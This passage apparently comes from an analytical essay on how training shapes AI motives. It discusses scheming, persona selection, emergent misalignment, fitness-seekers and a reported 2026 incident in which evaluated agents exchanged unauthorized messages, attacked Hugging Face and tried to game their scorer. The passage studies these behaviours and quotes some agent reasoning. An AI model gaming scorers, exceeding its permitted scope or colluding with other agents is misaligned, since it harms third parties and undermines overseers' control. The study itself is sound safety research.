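A function can have a short description without having a low frequency. For example, a function that reports whether a string contains an odd number of 1s is easy to describe, but its output flips whenever any single bit changes, so its frequency is as high as possible. A schemer could likewise be easy to describe but hard for a network to learn. How sharply a function changes also depends on whether its inputs are compared as raw text or as the model represents them. Two prompts that differ by a few words may look very different inside a model that represents what those words imply. The bias toward low-frequency functions would then do less to prevent scheming than a comparison of the raw text suggests.

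### Short programs and fast programs

Solomonoff's prior ignores how long a program takes to run. A speed prior also penalizes running time, for example by dividing a program's weight by the number of steps it takes:

weight = 2^-L / (number of steps)

Program length and number of steps can favor different goals, because deception, as Byrnes accepts, takes extra computation to keep track of both the truth and the cover story. Suppose a schemer's program is 10 bits shorter than that of an AI with the intended goal. A prior based on length alone favors the schemer by 1,024 to 1. If the prior also divides each program's weight by its number of steps, and scheming takes 10% more steps, the odds fall only to 931 to 1. The odds would be even only if scheming took 1,024 times as many steps.

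Speed matters much more to one of the stranger arguments for schemers. Some people have suggested that the shortest program for a given output might simulate an entire universe with simple physical laws, where intelligent beings evolve, work out their situation, and produce the output as part of a plan to escape. Such a program could be short, but it would be far too slow to run under any realistic limit on computation. Carlsmith gives arguments of this type little weight, and Belrose and Pope object that neural networks look nothing like Solomonoff's method.

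Real networks have limits on both size and computation, so neither a simplicity prior nor a speed prior describes them exactly. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between size and computation out of their theory, so anyone who uses their theorem to predict an AI's goals would have to add an account of speed.

### How simple is a goal?

The experiments measured how networks label 100 images or fill in a table with 128 entries. Applying their results to scheming would require measuring how simple a goal is inside a large model and how strongly training favors simpler goals. Carlsmith and his critics don't share a measure of a goal's simplicity. He leaves open exactly how to count the parameters a goal uses, and his figure of 50 is a guess about how a model might store its concepts.

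The second step, converting bits saved into probability, matters as much as the first. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other work, saving 50 out of a trillion is negligible. But if a goal's probability halves with each extra bit, as a function's roughly did in the seven-bit experiment, then 50 bits shift the odds by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. Two people could therefore accept every number in Carlsmith's estimate and still disagree about whether simplicity makes scheming likely.

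It would be sensible to test a proposed measure of simplicity on small agents, since researchers can already see which goals those agents learn. For instance, the measure would have to account for why Koch and colleagues' agent favored color over shape while Brown and Young's agents tended to do the opposite. English words for colors and shapes are about equally short, so counting words wouldn't have predicted either result.

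## The human-like default and the persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) put a prior over characters, rather than over plans, goals, reward functions or programs as in the arguments so far. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Their essay, *The Persona Selection Model*, sets out in detail the view that an AI's motives come from human text. They don't claim the idea is original, and Pope and Cannell made similar arguments against Bensinger in 2023.

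The persona selection model starts from what it takes to predict text. In one example, a version of Claude that had only been pre-trained continued a story about Linda, who wants a recommendation from her ex-colleague David and doesn't know that he wants the same job. In the continuation, David gives her a lukewarm recommendation. To write this, the network needs some grasp of what each character wants and knows. A network that has learned to predict enough text can therefore simulate a great many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots from films.

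Post-training then consists almost entirely of dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe its effect roughly as follows:

1. Pre-training teaches the network a probability distribution over characters. This includes a range of guesses about the Assistant, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant. Characters who would have given that answer gain weight, and characters who wouldn't have lose it.
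3. The result is a new distribution over possible Assistants, which the details of a particular conversation can shift further.
4. To predict what the AI will do, ask what the Assistant would do.

This is Bayes' rule with characters as the hypotheses. The prior in step 1 has an advantage over Bensinger's lottery because it is the network's prior rather than the forecaster's. Anyone with access to a pre-trained network can sample from this prior and see which characters come up.

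Marks and colleagues say that the model also "constrains the hypothesis space", because they expect dangerous behavior to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment rather than from unpredictable alien drives.

### Three characters and a security hole

Suppose the Assistant could be one of three characters: a careful helper, a careless programmer or a saboteur. A training example shows the Assistant adding a security hole to a user's program without being asked. All the numbers in this table are made up:

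| Character | Prior | Chance of adding the hole | After 1 example | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 90% | 0.1% | 6% | 0.03% | about 0% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 10% | 60% | 26% | 7% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 50% | 34% | 74% | 93% |

After one example, the careless programmer is the more probable explanation, because careless programmers are much more common than saboteurs. But a saboteur is five times as likely to produce each example, so after the second one the saboteur is more probable. The network has also learned what else saboteurs tend to say and do, so training only on code could change how the Assistant talks about people.

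Now suppose the user asks for the security hole, perhaps to teach a class, and each of the three characters would supply it 95% of the time. The likelihood ratios are then 1, so the weights stay at 90%, 9% and 1% however many examples there are.

### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues ran much the same experiment on real models in 2025. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they took models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them, which means training them further, on a small dataset of answers containing insecure code. The models began to give toxic answers to general questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Marks and colleagues add that such models express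 desires to harm people or take over the world.

Further training changed the Assistant's behavior to fit a human idea of a bad person. This favors the persona selection model over one version of the alien view, in which the Assistant's behavior comes from a set of drives unrelated to any human character. If that version were right, the training might have changed only the code the Assistant writes, or changed its other behavior in a way that no English word describes. The result is much weaker evidence against an alien agent that merely plays the Assistant, since such an agent could switch to playing a villain when training rewards villainy.

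A commenter on the essay doubted that the result favors the persona selection model. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from programmers who don't know better, so people would also have called it a success for the persona view if the models had stayed pleasant. One author replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes, and estimated that about a sixth of them insert an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file.

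The table shows how both could be right. The careless programmer is favored after one example and the saboteur after three, so the prediction depends on numbers that nobody had measured before the experiment. The commenter conceded that another result is harder to explain away. A model trained to use archaic bird names went on to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and claimed that the United States has 38 states.

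If fine-tuning literally worked as the table shows, thousands of examples would leave the careful helper with negligible weight. But the same author noted in the exchange that broadly malicious answers are quite rare in these models, though more common than before. The character that gains the most weight may be one who sabotages code but is otherwise pleasant, or fine-tuning may only loosely resemble Bayesian updating. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the literal version somewhat too strong.

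Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report a stranger case in *Inoculation Prompting*. A model fine-tuned on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also became misaligned. Fine-tuning on popular tastes did not have this effect. They suggest that the network interprets the odd answers as malicious. That may be true, but few people would have guessed it from knowing someone with odd taste in music, so the case gives little support to the claim that we can predict these effects by thinking about human characters.

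### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Tan and colleagues mainly set out to prevent such side effects. Their method, inoculation prompting, trains the model on examples with an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, then omits that instruction when the model is in use.

The first test was harmless and involved fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on short math problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and all capital letters. The model learned both habits and kept them on unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered unrelated questions in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included the instruction, it reliably answered in French.

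They then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks to get a better score, and the unpopular tastes. It greatly reduced the broad misalignment in all three, although the models still learned the narrow behavior. The effect depended on the instruction's wording. On the insecure code, an instruction about subtle errors in code also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention errors had no effect.

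Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. In the table's terms, the instruction makes every character about equally likely to give the bad answer, so the answer is no longer evidence about which character the Assistant is.

Someone who expects alien goals could also have predicted most of this. If an instruction already makes the network likely to produce an answer, the error is small and SGD has little to correct, whatever is happening inside the network. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction makes the data less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. This explanation also covers the Spanish experiment, which is hard to describe in terms of character. So the likelihood ratio between the two views is probably close to 1 here.

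The method also doesn't explain why telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" can still bring out broad misalignment, even though that instruction never appeared in its training and includes no request for malice.

### What the Assistant shares with other characters

Evidence from inside the networks is more direct. If post-training built the Assistant from scratch, its internal workings might have little in common with those the network uses for people in stories. Marks and colleagues collect several findings that suggest otherwise:

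- Researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strengthens when fine-tuning makes the model misaligned. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning it up or down increases or reduces the bad behavior.
- Patterns that respond to sycophancy or sarcasm in human writing make the Assistant sycophantic or sarcastic when researchers add them artificially.
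- One direction in the network's activity separates the Assistant from other characters. It exists before post-training, where it seems to pick out helpful, professional people.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions. Researchers could read the emotional content of a text as accurately from a pre-trained network as from its post-trained version. Post-training rearranged this information but did not create it.

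Bensinger could accept that a network represents people in detail, since he said a system can model people without being like them. The emotion result is therefore about as likely on his view as on the other. The experiments that change the Assistant's behavior are harder for him to explain, because they suggest the network uses its knowledge of human traits to decide what the Assistant does.

Marks and colleagues point out a bias in this evidence. Researchers may find it easier to interpret patterns that come from human text than patterns that post-training creates. One study did find some new patterns, which made up under 1% of those examined, but even a small share could matter a lot.

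*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) tested how far traits carry over from one character to another. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. None of the stories contain AIs, and in 100 of them the adviser is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Afterwards, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

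In a second experiment, when told not to do something, helpful characters began talking about bees and dismissive characters began talking about crows. The Assistant picked up the bee habit more than the crow habit. When the researchers instructed the model to be unhelpful and dismissive, it picked up the crow habit more.

These results suggest that the Assistant shares a lot with human characters, but they don't quite fit the four steps above. In training, the Assistant wrote a story because a user asked for one. A careful helper would write a story about a saboteur on request, so the story shouldn't count as evidence that the Assistant is a saboteur. The researchers also see a possible conflict with the persona selection model, but their reason is that stories about people, with no AIs in them, changed the Assistant. A looser version of the model, in which changing one character also changes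 similar ones, would still fit the results.

Evidence also suggests that the resemblance to people has limits. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared how models and people choose their own goals while learning a task. Their choices differed, and telling the models to act like human participants barely reduced the difference. On a different task, most models still differed from people, though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed biases similar to people's.

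Marks and colleagues discuss other unhuman behavior, such as a model stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They compare the network to an author who is trying to write a knowledgeable character, the Assistant, but lacks the ability. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic. But if human-like behavior supports the persona selection model and unhuman behavior is explained as bad writing, very little could count against it. Anyone who uses the explanation should say beforehand which failures it doesn't cover.

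### The shoggoth and the operating system

Even if the Assistant is a human-like character, something else in the network might be able to overrule it, and then we could learn little about the AI from the character's motives. Marks and colleagues leave open whether there is any agency (roughly, preferences about the future and the ability to act on them) outside the character, and they describe two extremes.

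In the first picture, the network is a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and the Assistant is a mask it wears. The shoggoth plays the Assistant because doing so serves its own goals. It might stop in a sufficiently unusual situation.

In the second view, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside that simulation. The network has no goals of its own, so any goals the AI pursues are the Assistant's.

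They put a router between the two, a simple mechanism that chooses which character the model plays. Suppose post-training rewards a model for knowing things in general but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, who knows nothing after 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. The user would get a misleading answer, but a researcher who looked for dishonesty in Alice or Bob would miss the problem because neither character lies.

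Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect agency to stay within characters. The first is that post-training may mostly draw out abilities the network already has. The second is that a network that can simulate people pursuing goals already has a way to act as an agent, which SGD would probably adapt before building another. The second reason is a claim about inductive bias, like those about simplicity, except that here the simple solution is the one closest to what pre-training built.

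The evidence for the persona selection model is mixed. When someone asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual dialogue format, it continues the text as if the request were part of a computer file. A pre-trained network behaves similarly, and there is no sign of a hidden agent pursuing its own goals between conversations.

Another test gave a less reassuring result. The researchers wrote a user message saying that a coin flip would decide between an easy probability problem (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The message stopped just before the result of the flip, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to finish the sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it favored the outcome that the Assistant prefers, while the pre-trained network it came from usually gave each outcome a probability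 of about 50%.

So the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. This rules out the strictest version of the operating-system picture, in which the network only predicts. But the network itself may have acquired the preferences, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to every character, as characters' traits seem to carry over to the Assistant in *Story Imprinting*.

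Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a shoggoth's preferences more directly. They had models choose between pairs of tasks, then searched the network's activity for a direction that predicts how much the Assistant likes a task. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 with the measured preferences. They then told the model to play an evil character, whose preferences were slightly negatively correlated with the Assistant's (−0.15). The same direction still predicted the evil character's preferences, with a correlation of 0.24. Pushing the network's activity along this direction for one task and against it for the other could move the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six characters.

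The characters seem to share some of the mechanisms that produce preferences, even when their preferences differ. If a single agent, the "shoggoth", were behind all of them, its own preferences might shift every character's in the same direction. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of such a shift, which is some evidence against the shoggoth. But they used tasks such as math, coding and fiction, and a shoggoth that cared about something else might have no preferences about those.

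### Does long reinforcement learning wear the characters away?

Networks can become agents without any human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues note that networks starting from random settings have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone. Developers now also do much more reinforcement learning on language models, and Marks and colleagues think it is plausible that this could shrink the share of the final AI that comes from human text. They had not noticed the persona selection model getting worse at predicting behavior during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuitive impression.

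*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true of current AIs but argues that it will fail for superintelligent ones. Pre-training gives the network an inductive bias toward behavior that people can understand, which is why a few examples of helpfulness have a large effect. But no text describes how a kind superintelligence really behaves, since none has existed. Reinforcement learning on programming and math problems would have to take the character beyond anything in the data, and there is no reason to expect it to develop the way a person would by becoming wiser through reflection.

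One commenter answered that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either, so the comparison needs a specific alternative. Another expected no sudden break, and thought the traits that training had strengthened along the way would mostly persist, whether or not they were good.

A commenter on Marks and colleagues' essay suggested a slower failure, in which long training on agentic tasks preserves the Assistant character but distorts it. The Assistant might still be honest by its own standards, but those standards would now allow any lie that helps it finish a task. Other researchers expect training to produce fitness-seekers, AIs that want whatever gets their behavior selected.

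*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) comes closest to a test. It compares models trained with and without reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers. Models with this training performed more consistently across the characters they were told to play, but played them less faithfully. For example, they sounded less like a kindergartener when solving math problems as one.

This is some evidence that reinforcement learning weakens the influence of characters. However, the characters were temporary ones that a user requested. The same result would appear if training had made the Assistant so dominant that other characters could hardly displace it, which would fit the persona selection model well. The model families also differed in other ways. A better test would repeat an experiment like *Story Imprinting* at several points in one long run of reinforcement learning. If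 the human prior is weakening, human characters should affect the Assistant less and less as the run continues.

### Human-like is not the same as safe

Even if the human-like side is right about where motives come from, we would need a second claim to conclude that the AIs are safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) separates the two claims. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that training will give AIs a tangle of strange drives and that this will be catastrophic.

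Carlsmith calls a motive human-like if it is framed in human concepts, even if no human has that motive. Wanting to make as many paperclips as possible counts, as long as the AI means by "paperclip" what we mean. He thinks pre-training makes human-like motives in this sense more likely, because a network understands concepts such as honesty long before post-training shapes its goals. But he also finds it plausible that AIs' motives will be quite alien.

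Human-like motives can be dangerous. Human text is full of tyrants, con artists and slaves who rise against their masters, and its best-known AIs include HAL 9000 and the Terminator. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", it continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that goal, and think the network got it from stories about AI. The philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that an "evil" persona also recurs in experiments when nobody asks for it.

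The most worrying character is an assistant who behaves perfectly until it is powerful enough to rebel, because ordinary training can't remove it. If we add it to the earlier table as a fourth possibility, with starting odds of 1 to 900 against the careful helper, good behavior in training leaves those odds unchanged, as it does for Byrnes's schemers. Unlike the schemers' odds, these come from what people have written about AIs, so developers can change them by changing the pre-training data. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to that data led to worse behavior after post-training, while adding descriptions of well-behaved ones led to better behavior.

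Carlsmith also argues that alien motives might be safe enough. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If the first AI is safe because it refuses to lie to gain power, the second is safe too, as long as the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it encounters. He notes that image classifiers recognize most new photographs of cats even though they make mistakes that no person would.

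This argument depends on what the motive is for. If an AI reshapes the world to fit its goals as closely as possible, a small error in the goals could be disastrous, and Carlsmith thinks even an AI with exactly the right long-term goals would probably take over. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks such refusals can tolerate more error. He knows of no good argument that they are as fragile as long-term goals, but he hasn't shown that they are less fragile.

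In the example of two kinds of planner from the discussion of Bensinger's argument, the human-like kind wrote lethal plans 1% of the time and the alien kind 99% of the time, so the chance of a lethal plan depended almost entirely on which kind training produced. If the figures were 5% and 20% instead, raising the probability of the alien kind from 10% to 90% would raise that chance only from 6.5% to 18.5%. People who argue about whether AIs will be human-like often take the first pair of figures for granted.

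Carlsmith also thinks many people who worry about alignment count evidence on one side only. They take it as a bad sign when a chatbot behaves bizarrely in a new situation, but don't take it as a good sign when chatbots behave well in one, which is far more common. If bizarre behavior should change their probabilities, good behavior should too. A schemer would also behave well, though, so the good cases are evidence against other kinds of failure. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with alien motives could follow instructions safely, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on that once AIs are smarter than people.

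## The behavioral selection model and the July 2026 break-in

Fitness-seekers, which want whatever gets their behavior selected, fit neither of the two starting pictures well. Their goal isn't especially human, but it isn't arbitrary either, because it closely matches what training selects for. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) put fitness-seekers, schemers and AIs with a jumble of drives into one framework and ask how far training can select among them.

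### Finding a motive on the graph

The idea resembles natural selection. A network contains many "cognitive patterns", computations that affect what it does, such as one that makes a robot reach for trash when it sees some. When an action earns a high reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that produced it. Patterns whose actions lead to their own strengthening should therefore end up with the most influence. Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a motivation for X if it favors actions that it predicts will lead to X. They don't claim that anything inside the network looks like a motive.

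For an AI that learns to write code, a simplified version of their causal graph is:

actions → tests passed and rater's score → reward → influence after training → long-term power → paperclips

The rater is a second AI that grades the code. "Influence after training" means a motivation's influence over what the finished AI does, not influence over people. To predict how well a motivation will do, find it on the graph and ask whether an AI that pursued it competently would also bring about that influence. Three kinds do as well as possible:

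- Fitness-seekers want the influence itself or a close cause of it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that comes later, such as paperclips, and need influence after training to get it.
- Mixed collections of drives (Mallen and Shlegeris call them kludges) aim at things that come earlier, such as passing tests and pleasing the rater. In the right proportions these add up to maximum reward. Some of the drives may be mere habits that only certain situations set off.

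An AI with the motives its developers intend usually gets a little less reward. If a test contains a mistake, for example, an AI that wants to write correct code gets less reward than one that writes whatever passes.

Some motives gain influence only if the AI pursues them in a particular way. Suppose the training software also copies the reward into a log file, and an AI wants the number in the log to be high. The AI can get a high number by writing code that passes the tests or by editing the log, but the motive gains influence only in the first case, because editing the log doesn't change the reward.

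### Where selection stops discriminating

The three kinds can behave identically in training, so the likelihood ratios between them are 1. Mallen and Shlegeris leave the rest to "implicit priors", their catch-all term for considerations other than selection:

| Consideration | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Pre-training still shapes behavior after reinforcement learning, though probably less as the latter grows | Whatever the pre-trained model was inclined to do |
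| One general motive may take fewer parameters than many narrow ones | Fitness-seekers and schemers over mixed drives |
| Many different long-term goals lead to scheming | Schemers over fitness-seekers |
| Skipping a step of reasoning saves time | Fitness-seekers over schemers, and mixed drives over both |
| A schemer that only ever pursues reward in training may lose its other goal | Reward-seekers over schemers |
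| Developers describe the intended motives clearly to the AI | The intended motives |

They give no weights, and the considerations conflict. Someone who thinks the number of goals matters by a factor of 100 and speed by a factor of 2 will expect schemers rather than fitness-seekers. Someone who swaps those factors will expect the reverse. One commenter thought speed belonged under selection, because slowness should matter only if it reduces reward. Mallen replied that a network's depth also limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in one pass, whatever the reward.

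Even when selection favors one motive over another, it may not determine which one the model ends up with. Many current models probably finish training without trying certain kinds of cheating, so training never rewards them. If the intended motives start out 20 times as likely as reward-seeking, and selection favors reward-seeking by 5 to 1, the intended motives are still 4 times as likely.

Developers add another round of selection when they test an AI before releasing it. In an "honest test", they credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, which reveals its goal, while a schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse. If such tests caught 80% of reward-seekers and 10% of schemers (invented figures), passing them would multiply the odds of a schemer against a reward-seeker by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. So if the two were equally likely before testing,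 the schemer, which is more dangerous, can be more likely afterward.

### An AI that thinks about its goals

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, praised the model but objected that it leaves out reflection, which he expects to be one of the main influences on powerful AIs' motives. An AI with mixed drives might notice that two of them conflict and reason its way to a new goal. Training may never have rewarded that goal, so the graph may not include it.

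Mallen largely agreed. In a May 2026 clarification, he wrote that reflection might even be the dominant cause of AI motivations, though he still finds the model useful for the short to medium term. He also noted that much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection among our ancestors, and he expects something similar once AIs can remember more and communicate better. This is a large concession, because disputes about catastrophe are mostly about what a much more capable AI would want later, and the model may describe only the motives an AI has when training ends.

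The clarification also explains why it matters which motive an AI has, even when different motives produce the same behavior in training. An AI that cheats on tests because it wants reward has a reason to find new and more drastic ways to get it as it becomes more capable, but one that has only picked up a few cheating habits suited to its training tasks probably won't pursue a strategy unlike anything it did in training.

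### What happened in July

In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating AI agents on a set of hacking tasks when roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages. Around 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

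OpenAI let outside investigators read the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main motive for the attack seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed the agents were mainly after the answers. But they already had a way to get those. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the permitted method. That method could not work for an estimated 30–40% of the programs they had to attack.

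METR had AI analysts sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of those agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. When the analysts had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

### How probable was that motive?

These findings are about an immediate aim, and all three kinds of AI could have it. A fitness-seeker wants a good score, a schemer may need one in order to be deployed, and a mixed collection of drives may include a habit of gaming tests. The question is how probable the aim was under each hypothesis. In the table below, every number in the "prior" and "chance" columns is made up:

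| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of this motive | After the motive | Chance of the sacrifices | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker that wants its own score | 1/3 | 60% | 63% | 10% | 32% |
| Mixed drives | 1/3 | 30% | 32% | 40% | 63% |
| Schemer with some arbitrary goal | 1/3 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 5% |

The schemer gets only 5% because attacking another company is a poor way to get deployed, and OpenAI deactivated the research model afterwards. The agents also tried hard to fool the automated scorer, but METR found that they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* also concludes that scheming doesn't appear to be behind the incident, and calls the motive "score-seeking". The figure shouldn't be zero, because a schemer that understood its situation poorly might also have attacked the company.

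The sacrifices, by contrast, are evidence against a fitness-seeker. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and agents pressed one another to do it. An AI that wants only its own score has little reason to agree. But some of them thought they had already ruined their chances ("Our own utility maybe already near zero", one reasoned) and so had less to lose, which is why the table gives the fitness-seeker 10% instead of something much lower. Mixed drives explain the sacrifices better. On the persona selection model, a drive to help one's peers could come from human characters, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

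OpenAI's own explanation also comes close to describing mixed drives. As *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* reports, the company named four patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The last looks like an early case of the cultural change Mallen had predicted two months before.

But it is easy to list the right drives after the event. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their definition of a motivation is broad enough to describe any behavior, so some mixture of drives will always fit. If only a tenth as many of the plausible mixtures would have led to the sacrifices, the 40% in the table becomes 4%, the fitness-seeker leads again with 73%, and mixed drives fall to 15%. Cotra knew the field well and was surprised, having expected the agents to be stealing answers, so a 60% chance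 for the motive METR found partly reflects hindsight, or at least knowledge of what the agents believed about the scorer.

The 97 agents also should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence. Most were copies of one model, and they were reading one another's messages, so together they are much closer to one observation than to 97. The motive favors the fitness-seeker over the schemer by 12 to 1, and counting each agent separately would inflate that ratio to more than 10^104 to 1.

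### One arbitrary goal or a hundred

In the table, "some arbitrary goal" is a single hypothesis. Someone who takes the counting argument seriously might instead list 100 arbitrary goals (paperclips, staples and so on) and give each the same weight as fitness-seeking and mixed drives. Schemers then start with 98% of the probability instead of 33%. After the evidence about the motive, they still have 85%, with 10% for fitness-seeking and 5% for mixed drives.

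The evidence is as strong as before and still favors the fitness-seeker by 12 to 1 over any particular schemer. Fitness-seeking is the more likely explanation of the incident if the list has fewer than 12 arbitrary goals, scheming is more likely if it has more than 12, and the two are equally likely at 12.

Splitting "go right" in CoinRun had the same effect, but there an experiment could distinguish some of the versions. An AI that schemes for paperclips and one that schemes for staples would have behaved alike in July, so it makes sense to treat them as one group and ask how often training produces any member of it. The number of goals listed can't answer that question. Evidence can, however, distinguish between mixed drives, because one mixture might include a strong reluctance to break into other people's computers and another might not.

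The likelihood also depends on what "arbitrary goal" means. If it means that the AI has some odd long-term goal and wants a good score as a means to it, 5% is defensible. If it means that the AI's final goal was to find out how tests are scored, and that this goal was drawn at random from a million possibilities, the likelihood is one in a million. The incident is strong evidence against the second version, but hardly anyone who worries about schemers believes that version.

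### Lessons from the ape-language studies

In the 1970s, several research groups tried to teach apes to use language. In a famous anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her admirers thought she had invented a compound word, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences, but after reviewing the video recordings he concluded that Nim was largely responding to his teachers' prompts.

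In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI scheming risks repeating these mistakes. They warn against relying on anecdotes, running experiments without proper controls, and failing to state hypotheses clearly, including the null hypothesis (the ordinary explanation that a more striking one must improve on). They also think researchers are too quick to describe AIs as having human-like beliefs and desires.

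The warning about anecdotes applies only in part. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which is far better evidence than a few striking quotations. However, the 100 agents in the motive count had all joined the attack, and attackers were well under a tenth of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. Most of the others may never have found the messages. Among 533 agents that had been reading the messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

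Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These base rates show that cheating wasn't limited to one company's agents or one incident, but they don't show why the models cheat.

Like Nim's teachers, the model that interpreted the transcripts was uncomfortably close to its subject. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators did not have time to check the motive labels in detail. The labels also rest on what the agents wrote while reasoning, which may not fully explain what drove them.

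One candidate for a null hypothesis comes from Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who said in Scientific American, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Taken literally, this is wrong. The instructions ruled out other methods, and METR found that agents often recognized the attack as out of bounds. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." METR also found no case of an agent concluding that the attack was an intended part of the task, which counts against an innocent misunderstanding.

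A weaker version of the hypothesis fits the evidence much better. Perhaps the agents had no lasting interest in scores, but were very persistent at whatever task they had and not much restrained by rules. When a task is impossible, the scorer is the only thing left for such an agent to work on. The motive METR found might be 50% probable under this hypothesis and 60% probable if the agents were fitness-seekers, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The finding therefore does little to show whether the agents wanted high scores or were just persistent.

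Controls could separate them, and the lack of controls is the most damaging similarity to the ape studies. The investigators couldn't query the research model, and OpenAI's terms excluded the question of how the behavior arose in training. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation* complained that the investigators apparently couldn't run experiments that change one factor at a time. Another blamed the benchmark, because it told agents to hack, threatened to fail them for using the wrong method, and gave many of them tasks that nobody could complete. Without a comparison group that had only solvable tasks, it is hard to say how much of the behavior came from the agents rather than the test.

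*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* (August 2026) proposes some of the missing experiments. In one, researchers would train the model to believe that the grader rewards one action but that a different action will get it deployed. If reward-seekers chose the grader's action 90% of the time and schemers 10% of the time, one clear result would favor one hypothesis over the other by 9 to 1. That test wouldn't distinguish a reward-seeker from a merely persistent agent, but researchers could test for that difference by giving the model an impossible task and convincing it that nobody will score the run. An agent that cares about its score would then have much less reason to look for the scorer, while a persistent one might keep trying to finish the task.

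## Evolution as the reference class

Another way to set a prior is to look at how similar cases turned out. A group of such cases is called a reference class. For the goals of a superhuman AI, the best-known precedent is the human species. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI rely on it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". The argument runs roughly as follows:

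1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors by one standard, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, directly or through relatives.
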